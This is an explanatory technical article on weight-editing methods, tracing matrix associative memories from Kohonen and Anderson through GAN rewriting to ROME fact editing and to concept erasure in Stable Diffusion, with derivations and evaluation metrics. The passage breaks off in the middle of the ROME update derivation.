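# Cross-attention projections as linear associative memories: from ROME and MEMIT to concept erasure in image generators

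## Background: the two kinds of layer being edited

Model editing changes what a trained neural network outputs for chosen inputs by directly rewriting some of its weights, without further training. One family of methods treats a single weight matrix as a memory that stores input-output pairs, and replaces one pair with another by solving a small least-squares problem.

Some methods in this family edit facts in language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which rewrites thousands in one batch. Other methods edit text-to-image generators. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, which changes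 what a generator draws when the prompt leaves a detail open, such as the colour of roses. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which removes artists' styles, objects and nudity from a generator's output.

Editing a model's weights is appealing partly because it takes much less compute than retraining a large model. A TIME edit takes about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Edits that prevent unsafe images are also harder to undo than a filter that runs after generation, which anyone with a copy of the weights can switch off.

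### Vectors, matrices and least squares

A vector is an ordered list of numbers and a matrix is a rectangular array of them. To multiply a matrix by a vector, one takes each row of the matrix in turn, multiplies its entries by the matching entries of the vector, and adds up the products. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra*, give this example:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 & -1 \\ -2 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ -4 \end{bmatrix}$$

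Multiplying by the matrix $W$ turns a vector of three numbers into a vector of two. This map is linear, meaning that $W(\alpha x + \beta y) = \alpha Wx + \beta Wy$ for any vectors $x, y$ and numbers $\alpha, \beta$. Every linear map between such vectors is multiplication by some matrix.

Linearity limits which edits are possible. If one input is a linear combination of two others, its output is the same combination of their outputs, so changing its output means changing at least one of theirs. Much of the work on these methods deals with that constraint.

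Given input vectors $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and wanted outputs $v_1, v_2, \dots$, least squares finds the matrix $W$ that minimizes the sum of squared errors $\sum_i \|Wk_i - v_i\|^2$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector.

### The feed-forward block of a language model

A language model of the GPT type splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token it keeps a vector, the running state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to it. Attention adds information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. With $h$ for the vector that enters the block, the block computes

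$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(h)\big)$$

and the layer adds $m$ to the running state.

The formula has four steps, starting from the innermost. The function $\gamma$ rescales the vector to a standard size. The matrix $W_{in}$ expands it, typically to four times its original length, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Finally, $W_{out}$ projects the long vector back to the original length.

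Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a 16-layer model whose feed-forward layers expand each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and then shrink it back. For a typical input, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 numbers were above zero after the nonlinearity. They also calculated that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, the architecture that GPT models share.

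ROME and MEMIT edit the matrix $W_{out}$, which the ROME paper writes as $W_{proj}$. The block as a whole is not linear because it contains $\sigma$, but its last step is an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the least-squares algebra applies only to that step. The input to this step is the long vector after the nonlinearity, which already depends on all the text up to the token in question. The output is added directly to the running state, with nothing in between to weaken or redirect it.

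### Cross-attention in a text-to-image model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. The network learns to do this by training on images with random noise mixed in and predicting the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation by running this process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands to full size at the end. Stable Diffusion, the public model that TIME and UCE edit, follows their design. Its noise-removing network is a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions.

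A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, the text embedding $c_i$ for token $i$. It mixes information between tokens, so the embedding for "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" differs from the one in "a pack of roses". In Stable Diffusion, the encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and it accepts at most 77 tokens. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the U-Net at about 860 million parameters and the text encoder at 123 million.

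Text and image meet in the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. Each such layer has two matrices that act on the text embeddings, the key projection $W_K$ and the value projection $W_V$:

$$k_i = W_K c_i \quad \text{(attention key)}, \qquad v_i = W_V c_i \quad \text{(attention value)}$$

A third matrix turns the features of the unfinished image at each position $p$ into a query vector $q_p$. The layer takes the inner product of that query with every attention key (multiply matching entries, add up), which gives one score per token, and converts the scores into weights:

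$$a_{p,i} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_p \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_p = \sum_i a_{p,i}\, v_i$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the attention keys. The first formula is the softmax function, so the weights are positive and sum to one over the tokens of the prompt. The output $o_p$ is therefore a weighted average of the attention values, and the layer passes it to the rest of the U-Net. Each layer runs several copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel.

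The attention weights at each image position must sum to one, so an edit that raises one token's score there lowers the weight of every other token, even though the edit doesn't change their attention values. Nothing similar happens in the feed-forward block.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose key and value projections together make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. Orgad and colleagues chose to edit these matrices because $k_i$ and $v_i$ depend only on the text, not on the denoising step or the image, so a single change to $W_K$ and $W_V$ applies throughout denoising.

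The formulas above apply to the U-Net generators that the 2023 editing methods modified. Later generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer that has separate trainable weights for text tokens and image tokens, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes.

### Two meanings of "key" and "value"

The terms "key" and "value" are easy to confuse here because they mean different things in attention and in associative memory. In attention, they are two vectors that a layer computes for each token. When a matrix is treated as an associative memory, the key is its input and the value is its output. The first ROME paper notes in a footnote that its keys and values are unrelated to those of self-attention.

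The words "key" and "value" have different meanings in attention and in associative memory, and both apply when editing cross-attention in image generators. For an edit to $W_K$, the attention key is the output of the edited matrix and is therefore a memory value. Writing "memory" or "attention" before each use of "key" or "value" avoids confusion.

| Edited matrix | Memory key (input) | Memory value (output) | What uses the output |
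|---|---|---|---|
| $W_{out}$ in a feed-forward block | The expanded vector after the nonlinearity | The vector $m$ that the block produces | The running state, by addition; later layers work from the sum |
| $W_K$ in a cross-attention layer | The text embedding $c_i$ | The attention key $k_i$ | The softmax, which compares it with image queries to set the weights |
| $W_V$ in a cross-attention layer | The text embedding $c_i$ | The attention value $v_i$ | The weighted average at each image position |

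Geva and colleagues use "key" and "value" in yet another way. For them, each hidden unit in a feed-forward block has one key, its row of weights in the first matrix, and one value, its vector of weights in the second. A block with 4,096 hidden units therefore holds 4,096 memories. ROME and MEMIT treat the whole second matrix as a single linear associative memory, in which each key is a vector of all 4,096 hidden activations.

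### Fact editing and concept erasure

Researchers who work on fact editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit changes the object. If an edit to Paris succeeds, the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris", gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. Researchers mostly test with false facts like this one because a model cannot have learned them in training.

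To remove the style of the illustrator Kelly McKernan, Gandikota and colleagues change $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that the text embedding for the name yields roughly the outputs that "art", the harmless anchor concept, used to yield. A prompt with the artist's name should then give a picture in no particular style, while prompts that name other artists should give the same pictures as before. Concept erasure involves a name and a look, but nothing that corresponds to the relation in a triple.

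### How researchers score a fact edit

The standard test set is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME. It contains 21,919 false facts, each with reworded prompts and prompts about neighbouring subjects. Papers in this field regularly report three of its scores.

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, on the prompt used for the edit.
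- **Paraphrase success** is the same share on reworded prompts.
- **Neighbourhood success** is the share of prompts about nearby subjects, for which the old object is still correct, where the old object keeps the higher probability.

All three compare only two candidate words, which is fairly lenient, because an edit can pass for efficacy while some third word remains the most likely completion. Another test set, zsRE, consists of question-answering prompts. Its efficacy and paraphrase tests are stricter and require the right object to be the model's top prediction.

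The scores also need to be compared with those of the unedited model. Before editing, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 22.2% on efficacy and 78.1% on neighbourhood success, so a neighbourhood score of 75% after an edit means the edit did almost no harm to neighbouring facts. No single score means much without the others. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached 100% efficacy but only 10.3% neighbourhood success, because the model now gave the new answer for almost all neighbouring subjects. Many papers therefore report the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low.

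Two further measures apply to longer generated text. Fluency is an entropy computed over pairs and triples of consecutive words, and it drops when a damaged model produces repetitive text. Consistency is the word-overlap similarity between the text a model generates about the subject and reference texts about things that really have the new property.

### How researchers score an image edit

TIME borrows the scheme from language models under the names efficacy, generality and specificity. Orgad and colleagues generate 24 images per prompt and use CLIP to classify each image as closer to the old description or the new one. CLIP is reasonably reliable on the prompts used for editing. When the prompt names the new attribute, CLIP assigns 98% of the unedited model's images to that attribute.

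Object erasure is usually measured by classifier accuracy. Gandikota and colleagues generate 500 images for each of ten object classes and count how often ResNet-50, an image classifier, recognises the class. Accuracy should fall sharply for the erased class and hold for the other nine. Unedited Stable Diffusion scores 99.6% on French horns but 15.6% on cassette players, so a zero for cassette players after an edit is weak evidence that the edit worked. Nudity is counted by a detector called NudeNet, run on images generated from the 4,703 prompts in the I2P benchmark. Both measures use a fixed list of prompts, so they don't show whether other wording would still produce the erased content.

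The **CLIP score** measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors, and the score depends on the cosine of the angle between them. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed the score for judging captions in *CLIPScore*. They define it as 2.5 times the cosine, with negative values set to zero, and observed cosines from about 0 to 0.4. The editing papers report values near 31, which cannot come from that formula and appear to be 100 times the cosine. On captions from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, Gandikota and colleagues measured 31.32 for images from unedited Stable Diffusion and 30.41 for the real photographs, so a drop of one point does not necessarily mean a worse picture. It is also a little awkward to score Stable Diffusion's images with CLIP, because CLIP supplies the model's text encoder.

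**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every image to a feature vector, and each set is summarised by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its vectors. The distance is

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and identical statistics give zero. The reference set matters as much as the formula. Against real COCO photographs, unedited Stable Diffusion scores 14.49 in the UCE paper and the model with nudity erased scores 14.84; measured against the unedited model's own images, that same edited model scores 1.82.

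**LPIPS** (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the difference between two images as a weighted distance between their internal features in a pretrained network, with the weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Researchers generate each pair from the same prompt and the same random starting noise, once with the original model and once with the edited one. A low score means that the edit barely changed the picture, which is the aim for every prompt outside the erased concept. For the erased concept, a high score is better. If an edited model produces different pictures of the same general quality, LPIPS can rise while FID stays flat.

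## Matrix memories, from 1972 to the rewriting of an image generator in 2020

Two papers proposed in 1972 that a matrix could serve as a memory. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, offered it as an alternative to optical holograms, which others had suggested as a memory searchable by content. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, was modelling the brain. He assumed that each connection from one group of neurons to another changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. Both papers arrived at the same matrix, apart from notation.

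### The correlation memory

Suppose there are $n$ memory keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$, each with its own memory value $v_i$. The correlation memory is the sum

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^T$$

Each term is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector. Storing another pair means adding another such term, so every pair is spread over the whole matrix and no entry belongs to one pair alone. Multiplying by a stored memory key $k_j$ gives

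$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j^T k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i^T k_j)$$

If the memory keys are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two have inner product zero, the sum on the right is zero and the result is exactly $v_j$. Otherwise the result also includes the other memory values, each in proportion to the inner product of its memory key with $k_j$. Kohonen called this effect crosstalk.

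At most $d$ vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so crosstalk is unavoidable once the matrix stores more than $d$ pairs. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the matrix stores $n$ random key-value pairs, the power (squared length) of the crosstalk averages about $n/d$ times that of the wanted output. A matrix with 512 inputs and 512 random pairs therefore returns roughly as much noise as signal. Anderson's formulas give the same ratio, with the number of connections each neuron receives in place of $d$.

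Kohonen showed that the memory still works with most of its entries removed at random, because each pair is spread over the whole matrix. For a single stored pair whose memory key consists of plus and minus ones, keeping about 100 entries for each number in the memory value holds the error near 10%, however long the memory key is. In a simulation, he stored two patterns of 140 elements, each serving as its own memory key, using only 4,000 randomly placed entries of the full matrix's 19,600. A fragment of a pattern was enough to recover most of the rest.

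A matrix memory also responds to inputs that only resemble a stored key. Anderson calculated that when a memory recognises a pattern by comparing its output with its input, the score is proportional to the square of the cosine of the angle between the new pattern and the stored one. The score therefore drops by half at 45 degrees. With many neurons, a random pattern almost never comes within 45 degrees of a stored one, so the memory becomes more selective as neurons are added.

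### The least-squares memory

Kohonen's remedy for crosstalk, as Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) recount in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, was to choose the $W$ with the smallest total squared error over all the pairs. Put the memory keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the memory values as the columns of $V$. The error is then $\|V - WK\|^2$, and it is smallest where its derivative with respect to $W$ is zero, which gives the normal equations:

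$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The solution is $W = V K^+$, where $K^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that have none. If $C = KK^T$ is invertible, this equals $V K^T C^{-1}$. The least-squares memory is then the correlation memory $VK^T$ multiplied by $C^{-1}$, which corrects for overlaps between memory keys. The two memories are equal when the memory keys are orthonormal.

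The memory keys no longer need to be orthogonal for exact recall, only linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Then $K^+K$ is the identity matrix and $WK = V$ for any memory values. At most $d$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can be linearly independent, so a matrix with $d$-dimensional inputs can hold up to $d$ arbitrary associations exactly. Any key added after $d$ independent ones is a linear combination of them, so its output is already fixed. With more than $d$ pairs, the least-squares memory is generally a compromise among them.

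A small example shows the difference. Take two memory keys of length one, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with memory values 1 and 0. The correlation memory is

$$W = 1 \cdot (1, 0) + 0 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0)$$

Suppose a memory should return 1 for the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and 0 for $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. A correlation memory, which sums the products of each value and its key, gives $W = (1, 0)$. This returns 1 for $k_1$ but 0.6 for $k_2$. The least-squares memory, $W = (1, -0.75)$, returns 1 for $k_1$ and $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$ for $k_2$.

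Exact recall requires larger weights. The row $(1, -0.75)$ has length 1.25, compared with 1 for the correlation memory, and the weights grow as the memory keys get closer together. If $k_2$ were $(0.96, 0.28)$, the second weight would have to be about $-3.4$. Larger weights also affect the outputs for inputs other than the stored keys. For the input $(0, 1)$, the correlation memory returns 0 and the least-squares memory returns $-0.75$.

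Calling a layer a memory tells us little about it, because every matrix can be written as a sum of as many outer products as its rank, usually in many different ways. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Little by Little*, define a weight matrix as an associative memory in this sense, and teach a pretrained model new tasks by adding outer products while freezing the old ones. The description becomes informative when the keys correspond to something recognisable, and Bau and colleagues had some evidence that they do in an image generator.

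### A layer of an image generator as a memory

Bau and colleagues edited generative adversarial networks (GANs), the dominant kind of image generator before diffusion models. A GAN's generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image in one pass through its layers. It is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generators they edited took no text prompt. Most of the edits were to StyleGANv2 models with about 30 million weights, trained on photographs of churches, horses or faces.

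The aim of the 2020 rewriting was to change one of the generator's rules, so that the new rule would apply to every later image. One such edit puts hats on horses, although the training photographs contained no horses with hats and the original model never generated one.

These generators consist mostly of convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of a grid of features. A typical layer takes a vector of 512 numbers at each position and adds a contribution to a 3 × 3 patch of the output grid. Each output position holds 256 numbers, so the contribution has 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers. Bau and colleagues rearranged the layer's weights into a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, without changing what the layer computes. The key is the feature vector at one position, and the value is the patch that this vector produces.

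One memory key tended to match similar things in different images, and a memory value drawn alone, with all other positions set to zero, produced a small recognisable shape. A layer can be interpreted as a memory in this way only where neighbouring positions don't depend much on each other. To check this, "Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" used FID to compare patches drawn in isolation with patches of the same size cropped from full images. Layers 6 to 11 of StyleGANv2 scored best.

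### Changing one rule

Bau and colleagues changed a single layer of the generator and measured the error in that layer's output features instead of in the finished image. They had found that adjusting all the weights to reproduce a few hand-edited examples leads to overfitting, even with a penalty for changing other images. With so many weights to adjust, the generator learns the look of the examples and doesn't apply the rule they illustrate elsewhere.

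They also restricted the direction of the change, and the restriction comes out of the linear theory. Let $W_0$ be the existing matrix, which they treat as the least-squares memory for all the pairs the layer has stored. The edit should give the memory key $k_*$ a new memory value $v_*$ and otherwise keep the error as low as possible:

$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \|V - WK\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_1 k_* = v_*$$

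Because $W_0$ already minimises the error, the extra error of any other $W$ is exactly $\|(W - W_0)K\|^2$, the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys. Minimising the error therefore means changing these outputs as little as possible.

The constraint adds one term to the normal equations, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$W_1 K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the normal equations for $W_0$ and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ leaves

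$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

So the best edit has rank one, and its row direction $d = C^{-1}k_*$ depends only on the memory key and the key covariance $C$. The new memory value affects only $\Lambda$. Since $C$ is fixed for a given model, one can compute it once and reuse it for every edit.

The update changes the output for an input $x$ by $\Lambda\,(d^T x)$, which is zero if $x$ is orthogonal to $d$. The factor $C^{-1}$ turns $d$ away from directions that many memory keys share. In the example above, with $W_0 = (1, -0.75)$, suppose we want to change the memory value for $k_1$ from 1 to 3. Adding $2k_1^T$ gives $(3, -0.75)$, which returns 3 for $k_1$ but 1.2 for $k_2$, whose output should have stayed at 0. The direction $C^{-1}k_1$ is $(1, -0.75)$, which is orthogonal to $k_2$. Adding twice this row gives $(3, -2.25)$, which returns 3 for $k_1$ and still 0 for $k_2$. A real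 layer stores far more than 512 memory keys, so no direction is orthogonal to all the others, and the edit can only keep the total change in their outputs small.

### Solving it by optimisation

A layer of StyleGANv2 does more than multiply by a matrix. It also includes biases, a ReLU, normalisation and a step that rescales the weights according to the image's style, so no formula gives $\Lambda$ directly. Bau and colleagues kept the row direction from the linear theory and searched for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent, so that the whole layer $f$ would produce the target:

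$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_\Lambda \|v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^T)\|$$

For their main results they used a variant called projected gradient descent. It adjusts all the layer's weights freely for ten steps, then discards any part of the change outside the allowed directions, and repeats this for about 2,000 steps. One edit took around eight seconds on a single graphics card.

The user specifies the edit by selecting regions of generated images. To put hats on horses, for example, the user copies a rider's helmet from one image, pastes it onto a horse's head in another, and marks the heads of a few more horses. The paste supplies the target, and the marked heads supply the memory keys that determine $d$. Because the marked regions contain many slightly different keys, the method first rescales the features by $C^{-1/2}$ to even out their ordinary variation, then keeps the few directions in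 which the selected examples stand out most. One direction was enough for most edits, but replacing domes with spires used ten.

### What the edits achieved

Bau and colleagues measured three such edits on 10,000 images each. One added open-mouth smiles to faces, and the other two turned church domes into spires or into trees. They used automatic classifiers to check whether the edit had worked, and LPIPS to measure how much the rest of the picture had changed. Two of the baselines were fine-tuning all the weights and copying the edited pixels into matching places in other images, found with the Neural Best-Buddies algorithm. The table gives their results for the smiles and the spires.

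| Method | Smiling faces | Change outside the mouth (LPIPS) | Dome pixels changed to spire | Change outside domes (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.4% | – | – | – |
| Restricted directions, projected gradient descent | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| Restricted directions, $\Lambda$ optimised directly | 87.4% | 0.14 | 80.0% | 0.10 |
| Same layer, any direction | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 |
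| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 |
| Copying pixels | 94.8% | 0.32 | 70.0% | 0.08 |

The most important comparison for the memory idea is between the restricted edit and the one that changes the same layer in any direction. Removing the restriction raised the disturbance outside the mouth from 0.04 to 0.30, and outside the domes from 0.02 to 0.29, so the linear theory picked useful directions even though the layer is not linear. The directions don't fully explain the low disturbance, though, because optimising $\Lambda$ directly searches the same set of updates yet disturbed the images several times as much as projected gradient descent did.

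The edits themselves were not uniformly strong. The smile edit added only six percentage points, less than any of the baselines in the table, and the edit that replaced domes with trees converted just under half of the dome pixels. (Fine-tuning managed 10%.)

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared pairs of images for realism, giving 1,000 judgements for each comparison. They preferred the fine-tuned model's faces to those from the restricted edit only 8.7% of the time, and its churches 27.1% of the time. They preferred unedited faces to those from the restricted edit 50.9% of the time, which is close to a tie. For churches the figure was 63.8%, so the spire edit reduced realism somewhat.

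Another experiment comes closer to concept erasure. The church model sometimes drew text that resembled stock-photo watermarks, having learned it from its training pictures. An earlier technique, GAN Dissection, finds the hidden units most associated with an object and sets them to zero. Bau and colleagues counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images:

| Model | Middle of the image | Bottom of the image |
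|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to alter the buildings, while the rank-one edit left the rest of the image largely as it was. The rank-one edit generalised better than the 30-unit method, even though its target was an image which that method had cleaned. An edit that took glasses off faces was less clean and sometimes left the side pieces behind.

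The most surprising edit reversed the effect of windows on reflections. In a GAN trained on kitchens, adding a window to a wall normally also adds a reflection to a shiny table. Using 15 pairs of scenes with and without bright windows, the researchers found a rank-one change to one layer that made reflections dim when windows were added. They gave example images but no count of successes, so the edit's reliability is unclear.

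### From images to language and back

Bau and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by suggesting that people would want to rewrite other kinds of model too, such as the language model GPT-3. David Bau and Kevin Meng then led the work on ROME in 2022. Meng and colleagues cite Kohonen and Anderson for the linear associative memory and the 2020 paper for the constrained edit. They replace the search for $\Lambda$ with a closed-form solution, which is possible because the layer is fully connected. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author of ROME, also co-authored TIME, which brought the approach back to image generators in 2023.

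The GAN's memory key was a feature vector at one place in an image, which the user chose by pointing. Text-to-image models use a text embedding as the key instead, so the user chooses it by writing a prompt.

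## Editing one fact in a language model: ROME, 2022

Before Meng and colleagues built ROME, Geva and colleagues had interpreted feed-forward layers as memories, with one memory for each hidden unit. Each unit responds to certain inputs by adding its own vector of output weights to the layer's output.

To find out what the units respond to, they sampled ten from each of the 16 layers and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every unit, and 3.6 on average. One unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows.

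The output weights were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each unit's output vector into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the passage that activated the unit most strongly. In the lower ten layers the two almost never matched. In the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of units, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

In at least 68% of the examples they checked, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every unit in it. A layer's output usually combines hundreds of units, so a single unit is a poor target for an edit. ROME edits the whole matrix, so a fact in GPT-2 XL can correspond to a direction in the activations of a block's 6,400 hidden units instead of to a single unit.

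### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first looked for which of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers matter when the model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

The clean run processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every internal vector. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle", so the model loses much of its information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The restored run repeats the corrupted run but restores the clean vector at one token and one layer, then continues the computation from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the model needed.

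Two differences in the probability of the correct object $o$ measure this:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}[o] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}[o] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[o]$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model gave the right object an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. With much weaker noise, the total effect was too small to analyse.

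Restoring one vector of the running state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. The effect at this position was new. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model predicts the next word from them.

Attention and feed-forward blocks both add to the running state, so Meng and colleagues restored each kind of contribution separately. At the last subject token, feed-forward contributions recovered 6.6 points and attention 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. They restored ten consecutive layers at once because restoring a single layer's contribution did almost nothing. The 8.7 points for a single state are not comparable with these figures, because that state already contains everything that earlier layers added. These results suggest that the model accumulates a fact over a range of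 layers.

In another test, the researchers froze the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token to their corrupted values while restoring the running state. Restoring the state in the lowest layers had no effect, but restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. So the clean state in a low layer helps only if later feed-forward blocks can process it. By the higher layers, those blocks have already added what the model needs.

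From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

Some facts did not fit this pattern. The decisive token for "Windows Media Player" was the first one, "Windows", and for Madame de Montesson's place of death it was the word "Madame".

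Other researchers have since found the same two sites in quite different models. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor feed-forward blocks. They replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise, which avoids giving the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in four models, including some that don't generate text from left to right. The layers differ between models, though. In *Moir* (2026), recall peaked at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B but was spread over many layers in OLMo2. The traced layer can even change when the same fact is reworded, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) showed for the Eiffel Tower. Later work has also questioned whether tracing finds the best layer to edit.

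### Choosing the memory key and the memory value

ROME edits the matrix $W_{out}$ of one feed-forward block, which is in the 18th layer for GPT-2 XL. The edit needs a memory key $k_*$ that represents the subject and a memory value $v_*$ that leads the model to the new answer.

For the memory key, Meng and colleagues give the model short texts that end with the subject's name, and record the activations after the nonlinearity at the last token of the name. Because the preceding text affects these activations, they average over several texts:

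$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject and $x_j$ is a random prefix that the model generated. The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of two to ten tokens, but the appendix describes 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The exact number seems to matter little. With no prefix, the harmonic mean of the three CounterFact scores was 86.1 instead of 89.2, and with 60 prefixes it was still 89.2.

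GPT models process text from left to right, so the activations at the end of "Space Needle" cannot depend on the later words "is located in the city of". The memory key therefore identifies the subject but not the relation. A prompt about the tower's height that also began with "Space Needle" would produce much the same key, so the information about the relation has to go into the memory value.

To find that value, ROME leaves the weights alone and searches for a vector $z$ that would make the model give the new answer if the block produced it at the last subject token. Gradient descent adjusts $z$ to minimise

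$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o_* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt for the edit, $o_*$ is the new object, $P$ gives the model's ordinary probabilities and $P_z$ its probabilities with $z$ in place. The first term is small when the model completes the prompt with the new object.

The second term compares the model's predictions before and after the substitution on the prompt $p'$, which has the form "Space Needle is a". $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight $\lambda$ is 100. Without this term, $z$ could yield the right city but change the model's predictions about what the subject is, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. The term reduces the drift but doesn't eliminate it. After they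 made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The search takes at most 20 steps. A whole edit of GPT-2 XL, including the insertion, takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

### Inserting the pair

With $k_*$ and $v_*$ fixed, the remaining problem is the one that Bau and colleagues posed for the image generator in 2020: the new matrix $\hat{W}$ must return $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly and otherwise fit the old pairs, $K$ and $V$, as well as possible. Because ROME edits a plain matrix multiplication, this equality-constrained solve has an exact formula. The standard method, Lagrange multipliers, subtracts the constraint from the error, weighted by an unknown vector $\Lambda$ with one entry for each number in the output:

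$$L(\hat W, \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

At the solution the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ is zero. The error term contributes $(\hat W K - V)K^T$. In the constraint term, the entry of $\hat W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is multiplied by $\Lambda_i$ and by entry $j$ of $k_*$, so the derivative of $\Lambda^T \hat W k_*$ is the outer product $\Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the normal equations for the unedited matrix $W$ then leaves the same update as in the 2020 paper:

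$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The last step uses the fact that $C$ is symmetric. Requiring $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

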